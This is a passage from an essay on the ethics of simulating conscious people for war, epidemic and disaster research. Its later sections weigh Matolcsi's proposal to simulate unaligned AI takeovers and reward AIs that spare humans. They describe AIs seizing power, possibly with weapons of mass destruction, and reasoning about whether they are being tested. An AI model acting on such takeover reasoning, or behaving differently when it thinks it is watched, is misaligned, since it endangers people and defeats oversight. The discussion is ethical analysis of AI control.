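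He also proposes using simulations to "peek ahead" at dangerous technologies. Some inventions might destroy any civilisation that makes them, unless it takes special care. People could let a simulated civilisation build such an invention first, and if that civilisation perished, they would know to leave the invention alone or handle it very cautiously. This could work for a weapon that relies on physics we already understand, but it wouldn't reveal a danger that depends on undiscovered physics, because the programmers couldn't put that physics into the simulation.

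Saad also discusses challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect people to test a vaccine or treatment. These trials have helped against smallpox, influenza and malaria, but ethical worries sometimes stop them. Simulated subjects might let doctors respond faster to a new disease. The subjects in Saad's example are unconscious, which would remove the ethical worries if these subjects reacted to the infection as people do.

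Most of this research needs many runs. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene compares simulating the First World War to experience it as entertainment with simulating it to learn what caused it. One run may be enough for entertainment, but finding the causes requires varying the starting conditions over a very large number of runs and looking for trends.

Saad lists "catastrophic research" among the ways a simulation could itself be a catastrophe. Researchers who want to know how often something terrible happens will presumably run many simulations, and each may contain many suffering minds. If the simulations are misleading, people outside them may also take the wrong precautions.

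In 2023 Saad gave rough probabilities for all this. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that people would run thousands of large social simulations within a century, barring an early catastrophe or strict regulation. He put the chance that large simulations with conscious minds become feasible at about 60 per cent, provided technological progress isn't halted. If they do become feasible, he gave these estimates:

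- about 60 per cent that people run them on a large scale intentionally
- about 40 per cent that people run them on a large scale without believing that the minds inside are conscious
- about 25 per cent that nobody runs them on a large scale.

The figures add up to more than 100 because the first two outcomes can both happen. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.75 gives a 45 per cent chance that people eventually run thousands of large simulations with conscious inhabitants. Saad puts the chance of a universal ban at about 5 per cent. He thinks it more likely, at about 15 per cent, that humans lose control to artificial agents that choose not to run such simulations.

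These are one philosopher's guesses. In the survey by Caviola and Saad two years later, the median participant gave a 50 per cent chance that somebody creates a conscious computer system by 2050, and 65 per cent by 2100. Saad's 60 per cent looks a little high beside those answers, because a single conscious system is presumably easier to make than a society of them. But his estimate covers a longer period and assumes that progress continues.

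Saad argues that even a superintelligent system might still run simulations, because it couldn't do enough computation to predict a society exactly from fundamental physics.

### Twenty million deaths for five percentage points

Suppose researchers want to know how often a certain kind of crisis ends in war. Each run of their simulation contains 10 million people, and if war breaks out, 400,000 of them die in it. The true chance of war in the simulation is 50%, so an average of 200,000 people die in war per run.

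The researchers run the simulation *n* times and use the share of runs with a war as their estimate. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true chance. With *p* at 0.5 and a hundred runs, the standard error is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. After about 20 million simulated deaths, the researchers have learned that the chance of war is probably between 40 and 60 per cent.

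Because *n* is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many runs.

| Runs | Standard error, in percentage points | Expected simulated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 5 million |
| 100 | 5 | 20 million |
| 400 | 2.5 | 80 million |
| 2,500 | 1 | 500 million |

The number of deaths rises in proportion to the number of runs, but researchers learn less from each extra run. Going from 25 runs to 100 adds 3 million deaths for each point of error removed, while going from 100 to 400 adds 24 million per point.

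The standard error also does not account for ways the simulated world may differ from the outside one. If the simulated generals are slightly too cautious, for example, the estimate might be off by 10 points however many runs there are. The total error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, would then be 11.2 points after 100 runs and 10.3 after 400, so the extra 300 runs, and the 60 million deaths in them, would reduce the error by less than one point.

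Researchers will often want to know whether a precaution works, since an estimate can save lives only if someone acts on it. They need one batch of runs with the precaution and another without it, and both batches contribute error. Suppose the precaution lowers the chance of war from 50 per cent to 45. The researchers need about 800 runs in each batch for that drop to equal two standard errors, and about 300 million people would die across the two batches.

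If the war is rare, the relative precision of the estimate depends on how many wars the researchers see. To estimate the risk to within about a tenth of its size, they have to see roughly a hundred wars, however small the risk is. If war breaks out in one run in a hundred, they need 10,000 runs with 100 billion inhabitants, Bostrom's figure for everyone in an ancestor simulation.

Researchers could avoid many of these deaths. Someone who only wants to know how often crises end in war can record the result once the missiles launch, then make every warhead fail and let the 10 million people carry on with their lives. Greene warns that modifying a simulation can make it irrelevant to the question under study. That is a good reason not to interfere before the launch, but it doesn't apply once the result is recorded. The bombs need to explode only if the researcher is studying what happens next,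 such as famine or the rebuilding of cities.

The table's figures also apply only if the survivors of each run live on. If the researcher switches off each world as soon as she has her answer, she ends a billion lives over a hundred runs.

### Adding the lives outside

Suppose a war outside the simulation would kill 200 million people, and a hundred runs teach researchers enough to lower its chance by one percentage point, saving an expected 2 million lives. If the simulated people are certainly conscious, 20 million die in the simulations to save those 2 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they are conscious, the expected deaths in the simulations equal the expected lives saved. At the same probability, 400 runs would raise the expected deaths to 8 million, and the research would have to lower the chance of war by four percentage points to save as many.

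The benefit could also be smaller than researchers hope, or negative, because attackers can learn from a war simulation too. Saad describes a drug company that used a computer model to look for safe and useful molecules. To prepare for a conference, its researchers changed the model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, it identified 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be about as poisonous as one of the deadliest chemical weapons, or more so. The researchers had worked in the field for decades without thinking much about this kind of misuse.

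Counting only deaths leaves out the rest of the simulated people's lives, which they wouldn't have had without the research. The next table shows totals for whole lives, using the earlier scale. The totals are for a hundred runs, with a 10 per cent chance that the simulated people are conscious, and they include 10 points for each of the 2 million people saved outside the simulations, or 20 million points. Under the simple asymmetry, only the net-negative lives among those created count, as before.

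| How the simulated lives go | Total view, in millions of points | Simple asymmetry, in millions of points |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors at 6, victims at 3 | +614 | +20 |
| Survivors at 6, victims at −9 | +590 | +2 |
| Everyone at −3 | −280 | −280 |

On the total view, the lives inside the simulation matter far more than the research does. In the first two rows, the simulation would be worth running even if nobody learned anything from it. But this doesn't justify the war, because the researchers could run the same worlds and make the warheads fail, leaving all 10 million people in each run at 6. That would score 600 with no benefit outside the simulation. This is lower than the first row's score, so the total view allows the bombs to fall if the victims still have lives worth living. It is higher than the second row's, so if the victims die in enough misery to make their lives net-negative,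 the researchers should save them and give up the knowledge.

Under the simple asymmetry, the second row is only just permissible, and it becomes impermissible if the chance of consciousness is above about 11 per cent. In the first row nobody has a net-negative life, so there is no objection to creating anyone. But the victims still lose something by dying, and the researchers could have prevented their deaths. If each victim loses 3 points, the expected loss is 6 million points, less than the 20 million gained outside the simulation.

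Suffering-focused views must also count the suffering the runs could prevent, because a nuclear war outside the simulation would burn and poison people too. If dying in the war is equally bad inside and outside, a hundred runs cause about as much of this suffering as they prevent, and four hundred cause more unless they also prevent much more. On these views, the survivors' happiness doesn't help justify the runs. If everyone inside has a net-negative life, the expected number of miserable lives is 100 million, and saving 2 million people outside from the war is very unlikely to make up for that.

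Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends in themselves. A simulated challenge trial clearly uses its subjects, because it doesn't work unless they get infected. The war researcher also created all 10 million people in each run to see what would happen to them, though she could call any deaths a side effect, since she would be just as satisfied with a hundred peaceful runs. If she could make the warheads fail without losing any data but doesn't, she is treating the victims merely as means.

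Such a ban is hard to apply to people who have only a 10 per cent chance of being conscious. If the slightest chance of consciousness triggered it, researchers could hardly run any complicated program, but if it required certainty, it would never protect simulated people. Its defenders could set a threshold somewhere in between, or treat a violation as more serious the likelier the person is to be conscious, but they would then be doing some of the arithmetic they wanted to avoid.

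### How people weigh happy lives against miserable ones

On the total view, a point of happiness and a point of suffering count equally. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants to test whether ordinary people also weigh them equally.

In the first, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest were extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. Participants then said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was about 76 per cent, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants answered a similar question about the share of happy time within each person's life, and their average was 75 per cent.

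Perhaps people just think that torture is more intense than falling in love. A second experiment therefore used a scale from −100 to +100 and varied the intensity of both feelings:

| Happiness | Suffering | Average share of happy people required |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% |

In a third experiment, participants were told that the happiness and suffering were both mild and equally intense, and that the people in the world would regard an hour of each, taken together, as neutral. The average requirement fell to 62 per cent. The most common answer was 51, and 37 per cent of participants said 50 or 51. So a good part of the original demand for extra happiness probably came from people thinking of suffering as more intense. But many participants still gave suffering more weight when the intensities were equal.

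The answers changed when the question was about adding one person. Participants imagined a million people with neutral lives and judged how much better or worse the world would be with one more person in it. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, adding an extremely happy person averaged 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one averaged 3.08, about equally far from 4. Caviola and colleagues found the same symmetry when the new person joined an empty world or one with 10 billion people. On average, then, participants didn't share the procreation asymmetry, because they thought creating a happy person made the world better.

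Participants preferred smaller unhappy populations to larger ones more strongly than they preferred larger happy populations to smaller ones. But they slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Someone with these preferences might not think that 400 runs of a happy simulated world are better than 100, but would probably think that 400 runs of a miserable one are worse.

In a more recent experiment, described in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics* (2024), Allanson and Robson asked 115 British adults to divide scarce resources between two groups. The participants' choices affected both the groups' health and whether people existed. Allanson and Robson estimated from 5,060 observations that 98.7 per cent of participants were averse to inequality, meaning they would give up some total health to help the worst-off. The later version of the paper, *Experimental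 estimation of preferences on population health ethics*, reports that the largest group of participants, 39.2 per cent, maximised the total. Aversion to inequality counts against a simulation in which most people do well and a few die horribly, even if the total is high.

Some smaller studies suggest a much stronger aversion to suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a pilot by Caviola and colleagues in which 172 participants said what ratio of happy to unhappy people would make them willing to push a button that creates a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. In a separate survey of 99 people, about 45 per cent said no number of added happy years would make them accept one minute of extreme suffering.

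In the war simulation, 2 per cent of the inhabitants die in an average run, which leaves 49 survivors for each victim. If each victim's life is as bad as torture and each survivor's is very happy, the world easily passes the three-to-one test but fails the button test. The button test is closer to what the researcher does, because it is about creating a world, not just judging one.

Caviola and colleagues also describe an older pilot in which 14 people could cause someone a minute of intense pain to give others pleasure. All 14 refused when this would give ten other people a minute of similarly intense pleasure, and 13 said no number of people would be enough. People may object to causing suffering for others' benefit even when they would accept a world that contains the same mixture of pain and pleasure.

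Treating any of these figures as an exchange rate would be a mistake. Some answers are hard to defend. Participants in the 2022 experiments tended to prefer adding new suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average happiness, although their preference for the better total grew stronger when Caviola and colleagues prompted them to reflect. A commenter on the forum post *The psychology of population ethics* says that people find it very hard to think only about the new person rather than the effects on parents and society. None of these studies covered creating a bad world to save lives in another.

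### Consent, necessity and the rules for experiments

Medical ethics has rules for research that harms some subjects to help others. The Nuremberg Code, which judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, requires that subjects consent voluntarily and that the experiment produce results researchers can't get in any other way. It also rules out experiments where there is reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the doctors are also subjects. A simulated nuclear war with conscious inhabitants would break the rules on consent and death, however valuable its results.

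In a well-run challenge trial, by contrast, the subjects are volunteers who know what the doctors will do, and the doctors choose a disease that they can treat or that is unlikely to seriously harm healthy adults.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, worries that a simulated person may spend her whole life as dependent on her maker as a small child is on her parents, even if she has an adult's mind. Like a child, she cannot consent to being created. To explain when creating such a person is wrong, Chomanski imagines a genie making an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alter the child's personality or kill her. It would be permissible for Balthasar to accept if everybody in his world reliably did what justice requires, but not if people were cruel, because somebody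 would almost certainly abuse the power.

Chomanski concludes that creating vulnerable people may be permissible if others won't exploit them, and that whether others will depends mostly on institutions. A disaster researcher may be much kinder than anyone in the genie's second world, but her experiment requires her to put people in danger and withhold help. A review board that promised to protect simulated people from exploitation would have to reject most such experiments or require researchers to rescue the victims.

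Saad thinks simulations could sometimes make consent easier. For example, a volunteer might let researchers emulate her brain, and the copy would wake up remembering that she had agreed to take part. If the copy changed her mind when the fever started, the researchers would have to let her leave. They would also need to offer her a decent life elsewhere, since she couldn't go home to the volunteer's family. Consent could also undermine a study of how people behave in a panic, because subjects who know they are in an experiment may not panic.

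Many countries tell scientists who experiment on animals to replace the animals where they can, use as few as possible, and reduce the pain of those they use. All three rules apply easily to simulated people. Researchers should use unconscious models where these are good enough. They should choose the number of runs based on the precision they need rather than the computer time they have. In a simulated nuclear war, they should stop the warheads once they have their result.

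In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. As BioEdge quotes him, we should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A simulated mouse would then get the same protection as a laboratory mouse. In the talk *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation. By the same reasoning, a simulated human should get the same protection as a human research subject.

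Saad suggests replacing some animal experiments with simulated animals that are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences. The second kind would be useful for some drug trials, but not much help in testing painkillers, because it would never feel pain.

In *Experimental animals*, Kitcher (2015) cites the discovery of insulin, which harmed a small number of animals and saved millions of lives. He calls it a very special case and says that most animal experiments can't offer such a clean balance of benefit over harm. If its inhabitants are conscious, the simulated war is certain to kill 20 million people, for an expected saving of 2 million lives. The insulin case gives the war's defenders little support unless they expect a far larger benefit or think it very unlikely that the inhabitants feel anything.

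Other philosophers want stricter limits. Chomanski cites Thomas Metzinger, who favours banning research into artificial consciousness because researchers might create enormous suffering without realising it, and John Basl, who proposes more modest safeguards. A ban would prevent simulated wars with conscious victims, but it would also prevent harmless studies with consenting volunteers.

### Whether unconscious models would do

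Researchers already study disasters without simulating anyone's mind. Saad cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, which modelled how a nuclear war would affect the world's food supply and estimated that a large war between the United States and Russia would kill five billion people. The model had to represent things like smoke, climate and crops, but not people who could feel hunger.

Simple epidemic models track the sizes of groups, not individual people. They divide a population of *N* into those who can still catch the disease (*S*), those who are infectious (*I*) and those who have recovered. The number of new infections each day is β × *S* × *I* / *N*, where β reflects how often people meet and how easily they infect one another. In a city of a million with 1,000 infectious people, nobody yet immune and β at 0.3, about 300 people catch the disease on the first day. A researcher can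 lower β to represent a lockdown and run the model a million times without harming anyone.

A model with individuals in it can also be very crude. In a 1971 model that Saad mentions, Thomas Schelling gave his agents a slight preference for neighbours of their own kind and a rule for when to move. Even with this slight preference, the agents ended up in segregated groups.

Greene gives a reason to think that more accurate models won't be so harmless. He argues that simulated people will behave as we would expect unsimulated people to only if the processes that govern them nearly match those of the human mind. He also accepts that a system with those processes would be conscious whatever it is made of. So we should expect the people in an accurate simulation to be conscious, and a researcher who runs one risks making them suffer.

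This is convincing if the researcher needs to know what particular people would do in unfamiliar circumstances, but many questions don't require that. An insurance company can predict roughly how many of its customers will crash next year without knowing what any one driver will do. Individual differences partly cancel out in a large group, so the model only has to get the overall pattern right.

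Humanlike behaviour may also be possible without humanlike processing. Saad notes that people could fill large simulations with agents trained by machine learning, which may not be conscious. Today's language models can hold a conversation much as a person would, although they work very differently from a brain. This weakens Greene's inference, but it doesn't show that using such agents as simulated victims would be morally safe. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey thought the first conscious computer systems would most likely be machine-learning systems.

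One could also resist Greene by denying that matching the mind's processes is enough for consciousness. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with a brain, from a duplicate, which also has the brain's relevant measurable properties and causal processes. If consciousness requires a duplicate, researchers could simulate people with perfect accuracy and those people would feel nothing. But researchers would need to be confident of that before releasing a simulated plague, and the disagreement between Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith gives them little reason for such confidence.

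Aggregate models contain only the factors that somebody thought to include, so they are least useful for finding the unknown dangers that Saad hopes to discover by peeking ahead. They can also mispredict human behaviour, which has so many influences that perfectly accurate predictions seem nearly impossible, though the models might still predict broad trends. The Prindle Institute's *Computer Simulations and the Ethics of Predicting Human Behavior* discusses the Modeling Religion Project, which has built models of religious violence and extremism, and a related project that models policies for settling refugees in Norway.

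A model with no conscious people in it could still lead to real harm if a government acted on its results. Wesley Wildman, one of the project's directors, was disturbed when a model's results suggested that the best way to deal with an extremist group with a charismatic leader was to assassinate the leader.

Aggregate models have the most difficulty when a few people decide what happens. A nuclear crisis may depend on one president's temper, and his mistakes won't average out as they might in a large group. Researchers might then simulate 50 leaders and advisers in detail and use crude models for the other 10 million people. A hundred runs would put 5,000 possibly conscious people through a frightening few days, whereas simulating everyone in detail would put about a billion through a possible war.

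Chalmers doubts that fully simulated people could interact convincingly with crudely simulated ones. He is thinking of people with whole lives behind them, who remember long conversations with their friends and can call them. A president in a bunker mostly sees maps, reports and a few advisers, so the crude models have much less to imitate. For many questions, researchers could also ask people outside the simulation to play the leaders, as military planners do in war games. Those players can consent to take part and can leave the simulation after the missiles are launched.

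## Simulating AI takeovers so that people elsewhere are spared

A simulated war can save lives outside the simulation only if researchers learn something from it and act on it. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes simulations that might save people even if nobody learns anything from them. A civilisation that survives the arrival of very powerful AI would simulate many worlds in which such an AI seizes power, and would reward the AIs that spare their humans. An AI that seized power in an unsimulated world couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to spare people too. Those people might live far beyond the simulators' reach, for example in a branch of history that split from the simulators' own before either civilisation built its AI.

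### How the bargain would work

The danger Matolcsi has in mind is an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want. The usual example is an AI that wants to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but it has a use for the planet they live on. The proposal runs as follows:

1. A civilisation like ours builds a superintelligent AI that shares its values, and spreads across a large part of the universe.
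2. It spends a small fraction of its resources simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI, one that is clever enough to take over its world but hasn't yet built much smarter successors.
3. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to stop anyone building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It should then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them, and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
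4. The AI must make this change before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. Trying to find out first counts as breaking the rules.
5. If the AI complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own world, on condition that it doesn't torture anyone there. If it doesn't comply, they stop it, and the best it can hope for is a computer to run on.

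The timing in the fourth step matters because an AI in an unsimulated world would gradually discover that it wasn't in a simulation. As it colonised more of the universe, it would think it less and less likely that anybody was simulating so much space. By then it would already have made itself unable to harm the people on Earth.

If computers can't produce a convincing enough world, Matolcsi suggests using physical planets, with fake stars overhead and tiny robots keeping watch. He also hopes that AIs will read his post, because it is evidence that some humans would really reward AIs for sparing people.

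### Nelson's threat and Bostrom's anthropic capture

The idea of influencing someone by making them unsure where they are is older than Matolcsi's post. Nelson (2007), in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, points to a 2004 paper in which the philosopher Adam Elga applied it to a human villain, Dr Evil. While threatening the Earth from a distant base, Dr Evil learns that somebody has made an exact duplicate of him in a copy of his base, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. He can't tell whether he is the original. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should surrender, though he is "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. Nelson suspects that Elga himself wouldn't give in.

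Rolf Nelson had worked out a version for AI, which Turchin (2021) describes in *Message to Any Future AI*. In 2007, Nelson promised that if humanity ended up with a friendly AI, he would have it recreate a hypothetical rogue AI inside a simulation and switch the copy off if it destroyed humanity there. A rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy. Nelson added that he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then act as if he had made that one.

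Turchin thinks the plan's weak point is that a rogue AI may not believe that Nelson will ever have a friendly AI, or that a friendly AI could model the rogue one. On his blog, Nelson listed other ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered whether it was simulated, its makers might program it to assume that it wasn't, or its goals might concern only things outside any simulation. He thought the plan had a small chance of success but was worth pursuing, given the stakes.

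Nick Bostrom discussed a similar method in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". "Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about which observer one might be. The EA Forum defines anthropic capture as a way of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward.

Nelson's promise relied mainly on a threat, whereas Matolcsi's relies on payment. Matolcsi rejects torturing disobedient AIs, mostly for moral reasons. He also accepts that a clever AI might ignore threats as a policy, so that people have less reason to make them. But an AI would only lose by ignoring good offers.

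### Ten planets for one

Suppose an AI wants planets to make into paperclips and values every extra planet equally. Sparing the humans loses it one planet, the Earth, if its world is unsimulated, and gains it ten if it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations. Let *p* be its chance of being in such a simulation. The expected gain from sparing people, in planets, is 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1. This is positive when *p* is above 1 in 11, about 9 per cent.

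How high *p* is depends on how many civilisations survive and how many simulations they run. Suppose that a fraction *s* of civilisations survive the arrival of powerful AI, unaligned AIs take over all the others, and each survivor runs *n* simulated takeovers. An AI that thinks it equally likely to be in any of the takeovers, simulated or not, should then believe that

*p* = *sn* / (*sn* + 1 − *s*).

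For *p* to exceed 1 in 11, *n* has to exceed (1 − *s*)/10*s*. The next table gives the smallest whole number of simulations each survivor would need, and how many people those simulations would contain if each held 8 billion.

| Civilisations that survive | Simulations for a chance above 1 in 11 | People in them | Simulations for a chance above 1 in 2 | People in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 8 billion | 5 | 40 billion |
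| 1% | 10 | 80 billion | 100 | 800 billion |

Matolcsi wants at least the higher numbers, because he would like the AI to think it is much more likely to be in a simulation than not. The numbers also hold only if every survivor takes part and every simulation ends in a takeover. If only one survivor in ten takes part, each one that does must run ten times as many simulations.

Larger rewards would reduce the number of simulated people. With a reward of 100 planets, the AI only needs a 1 in 101 chance of being in a simulation, so at 1 per cent survival, one simulation per survivor is enough. The survivor gives up 100 planets, the same as for ten simulations at ten planets each, but creates 8 billion people instead of 80 billion. Matolcsi accepts that this makes no difference to an AI that maximises its expected number of planets. He still prefers many simulations with modest rewards, because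 a young AI might not reason like that, and a high chance of being simulated might sway it more than a huge reward. His worry is reasonable, but acting on it means creating many more people in dangerous worlds.

Sparing people may also require the AI to give up more than a planet. Turning the whole Earth into a factory might be the quickest way to start colonising space, and Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, which is vastly more than ten planets. But Matolcsi calculates that, even if hostile aliens are also expanding towards us, the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of everything it could reach by waiting a year. A survivor could therefore offer it ten times as much by giving up a ten-millionth of its own resources.

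In a 2025 comment on the post, a forum user called Noosphere89 objected that each extra constraint on the AI, such as keeping the Earth habitable, quickly makes the trade bad. This would be a serious problem if the AI had to give up a tenth of the universe to spare people, but it is much less serious if the AI has to give up a year or two.

### What happens to the people inside

The simulated AIs can't tell their worlds from unsimulated ones, so they should behave the same way in both. If the bargain persuades them, they will spare most people both inside and outside the simulations. If it persuades none of them, they will attack the simulated people, and nobody outside will benefit.

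Even then, the simulators don't have to let everyone die. Matolcsi's simulators step in when an AI starts harming people against the rules, because by then they know it has failed the test. By contrast, a researcher who simulates a nuclear war to study its aftermath has to let the bombs explode.

Deaths during the takeover itself are harder to avoid. A young AI may be racing to seize power before humans or other AIs can stop it, and the quickest way might involve weapons of mass destruction. Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet reward in proportion to how many people the AI killed, but would still give it two planets if it permanently left some people alive and free. An AI that killed 1 per cent of humanity would lose about a tenth of a planet. He admits that this is negligible compared with even a slightly better chance of winning the universe. He would expect such an AI to leave Papua New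 Guinea alone, but not to refrain from bombing the United States if that helped it win.

Suppose that every AI accepts the bargain but kills 5 per cent of people while taking over. If 1 per cent of worlds survive, a surviving world that runs ten simulations causes 4 billion simulated deaths. For each surviving world, there are 99 others outside the simulations where AIs take over, and the bargain saves 95 per cent of the people there, or about 750 billion. This ratio of deaths to lives saved is much better than in the nuclear war research, where 20 million people died to save 2 million. With 100 simulations per surviving world, the simulated deaths rise to 40 billion while the number of people saved outside stays the same.

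Some of the simulated worlds would also be deliberately worse than ours. If an AI sees that the humans around it are hopelessly disorganised, it may conclude that civilisations like theirs never survive to run simulations. Matolcsi therefore suggests simulating civilisations that are less coordinated and prepared than ours. An AI that takes over a badly run world could then suspect that more competent humans are simulating it.

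People who can't organise themselves to deal with AI may also handle wars and epidemics badly. The simulators could try to limit the incompetence to AI companies and governments' AI policies, but a world that failed at only one thing might look suspicious. Matolcsi also suggests giving the simulated world a much smaller universe, which harms nobody. Its AI might then suspect that the simulators' universe is far larger and that even a tiny share of it is worth having. This wouldn't fully replace the badly run worlds, because it makes the reward look bigger without making survivors look more common. But simulators who care about the people inside should try it first.

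### Being glad to have been created

Matolcsi proposes that anyone who runs these simulations should do everything they can to ensure that every being they create ends up happy to have been created. The easiest way to do this is to create nobody who could be unhappy. He would prefer the humans and animals in the simulations to be philosophical zombies or characters played by consenting actors from outside. However, intended zombies that behave convincingly may turn out to be conscious.

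Actors who know they are acting can leave when the bombs start falling, and they survive their characters' deaths. They would have to fool an AI that may be much better than any human at spotting bad acting, but the simulators could help by interfering with its senses. The acting might also take fewer years than it seems, because the AI knows the past only through records and other people's memories, so the simulation could begin shortly before the AI is switched on. Even so, a full world would need 8 billion actors, unless crude programs played everyone the AI never looked at closely.

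If neither stand-ins nor actors would work, Matolcsi would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough that even those who had suffered badly would eventually be grateful to have been created. Suppose the AI's bombs burn a simulated woman called Vera, who dies after a week of agony, and her whole life totals −3 points. If the simulators give her a thousand happy years worth 100 points, her total rises to 97.

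Vera may agree that she is glad to exist and still ask why the simulators, who were watching, let the bombs fall on her. Being glad of her life as a whole doesn't mean she forgives everything in it, so the simulators could satisfy Matolcsi's rule and still have wronged her. They could also cheat by editing her mind until she felt grateful. Matolcsi thinks gratitude may be hard to guarantee if the simulators also respect people's free will. He also mentions that not everyone believes every harm can be made up for, which is one reason he prefers actors.

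Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, consider a similar defence in the case of Emma, an imaginary emulation based on human brains. A company called OpenMind deceives, confines and repeatedly resets her to make her safe, and it might argue that enough pleasure would make up for all this. Bradley and Saad give three replies:

- Companies probably wouldn't pay for the pleasure, just as most farmers don't give their cattle happy lives.
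- Compensation doesn't erase a wrong. They quote Schwitzgebel, who points out that if he punches a colleague in the nose, he can make it up to her later but has still wronged her.
- A benefit to one copy of Emma does nothing for another copy that the company has deleted.

Cost is less of a worry for a civilisation that can give away planets. The point about separate individuals rules out making up for one simulated person's misery with someone else's happiness, but Matolcsi's rule already forbids that because it covers everyone. Schwitzgebel's point is the most damaging, because Vera's thousand happy years come after the burns and she never agreed to the exchange.

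We sometimes harm people without asking them first. A lifeguard may break an unconscious swimmer's arm while dragging him ashore, because he would otherwise drown. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin contrasts rescues like this with a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane as gifts for strangers he can't ask. He takes care not to hit anyone, but one bar breaks a man's arm. The gold may leave the injured man better off overall, but the rich man still has to answer for the injury, because nobody needed rescuing. Vera's case is more like the gold bars than the rescue. The burns don't save her from anything worse, since the simulators could have stopped the bombs, and any benefit goes to strangers in other worlds.

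The simulators would do better to use the same technology to rescue people before they got hurt. When a bomb went off, they could move everybody in the city to the afterlife and leave lifeless bodies behind for the AI to see. Vera would feel no burns, and since she would wake up a moment later with all her memories, it is doubtful whether she would have died. Her sister in the next city would still grieve until the simulators reunited them, and both might have been terrified for weeks. An afterlife could more plausibly make up for that grief and fear than for a week of agony. If the simulators have this power, Matolcsi's rule should require them to use it.

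### What the simulators owe the AI

Nobody can play the part of the AI, because the simulation is meant to show what the AI chooses. The simulators can't use only unconscious AIs either, because a conscious AI in an unsimulated world would then know that it wasn't being tested. They also can't tell their AIs that they are in a simulation, because an AI in an unsimulated world could then infer that it wasn't in one from the fact that nobody had told it so.

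OpenMind treats Emma in much the same way. It makes her believe she has escaped, gives her fake opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies, and erases her memory if she takes them. Bradley and Saad argue that the company wrongs her by creating her for its own purposes, lying to her on an enormous scale, confining her, and destroying many versions of her. They don't think it can plead self-defence, since it knowingly created the danger. Matolcsi's simulators would have an even weaker claim to self-defence, because an AI shut inside their computers threatens nobody outside.

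In the simulators' favour, they offer the AI far more than OpenMind offers Emma. An AI that cooperates gets planets, and Matolcsi wants even an AI that attacks people to end up satisfied that it was created. He suggests letting it retire to a computer of its own. Deceiving someone for a few years in a false world and then giving them a fortune is a much smaller wrong than Emma's treatment, but they still never agreed to be deceived.

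Matolcsi's terms for an AI that cares only about surviving are harder to reconcile with his rule. The AI would be sure to survive if it protected itself while handing power to a successor that shared human values. If it kept power but spared people, the simulators would toss a coin to decide whether to switch it off. If it harmed people unnecessarily, it would have at most a 25 per cent chance of survival. Matolcsi says he wants the AI to gain from its creation in every case, and a 25 per cent chance of living indefinitely may be better than never existing. But under the rule each being should *end up* glad, and an AI that wanted only to survive can't end up glad that someone switched it off. To keep the rule, the simulators would have to leave every AI running, even if only slowly on a small computer. This would weaken their bargaining position, because the AI would no longer risk being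 switched off.

Matolcsi follows the rule more closely when he considers an AI that is always miserable because the universe isn't yet made of paperclips, but that still wants to live so it can make more. The rule forbids creating such an AI. A miserable AI in an unsimulated world could therefore work out that kind simulators would never have made it, and feel free to kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts that risk. On the total view this looks like a mistake, because a few miserable AIs might protect billions of people. He treats the rule as a limit on what simulators may do, even when breaking it would save more lives.

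Some AIs might also want things that nobody should give them. If an AI loved fox-hunting, Matolcsi would offer it thirty planets instead of ten, provided it hunted only robot foxes that felt nothing. He concedes that there may be no acceptable deal for an AI that wanted to torture people, and that it may then destroy the Earth anyway. He also suggests tampering with the simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimates humanity's chances of survival, which should make an AI outside the simulation distrust its own estimate. He isn't sure this is permissible, and it does seem worse than lying to the AI about where it is, because the AI might no longer be able to find out the truth by thinking well.

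### Whether there are enough survivors to pay

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued against several weaker versions of the idea in a 2022 post. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, he agreed that an AI should accept if humans really offered it more than it gave up, but he doubted that the survivors would have enough resources to make such an offer.

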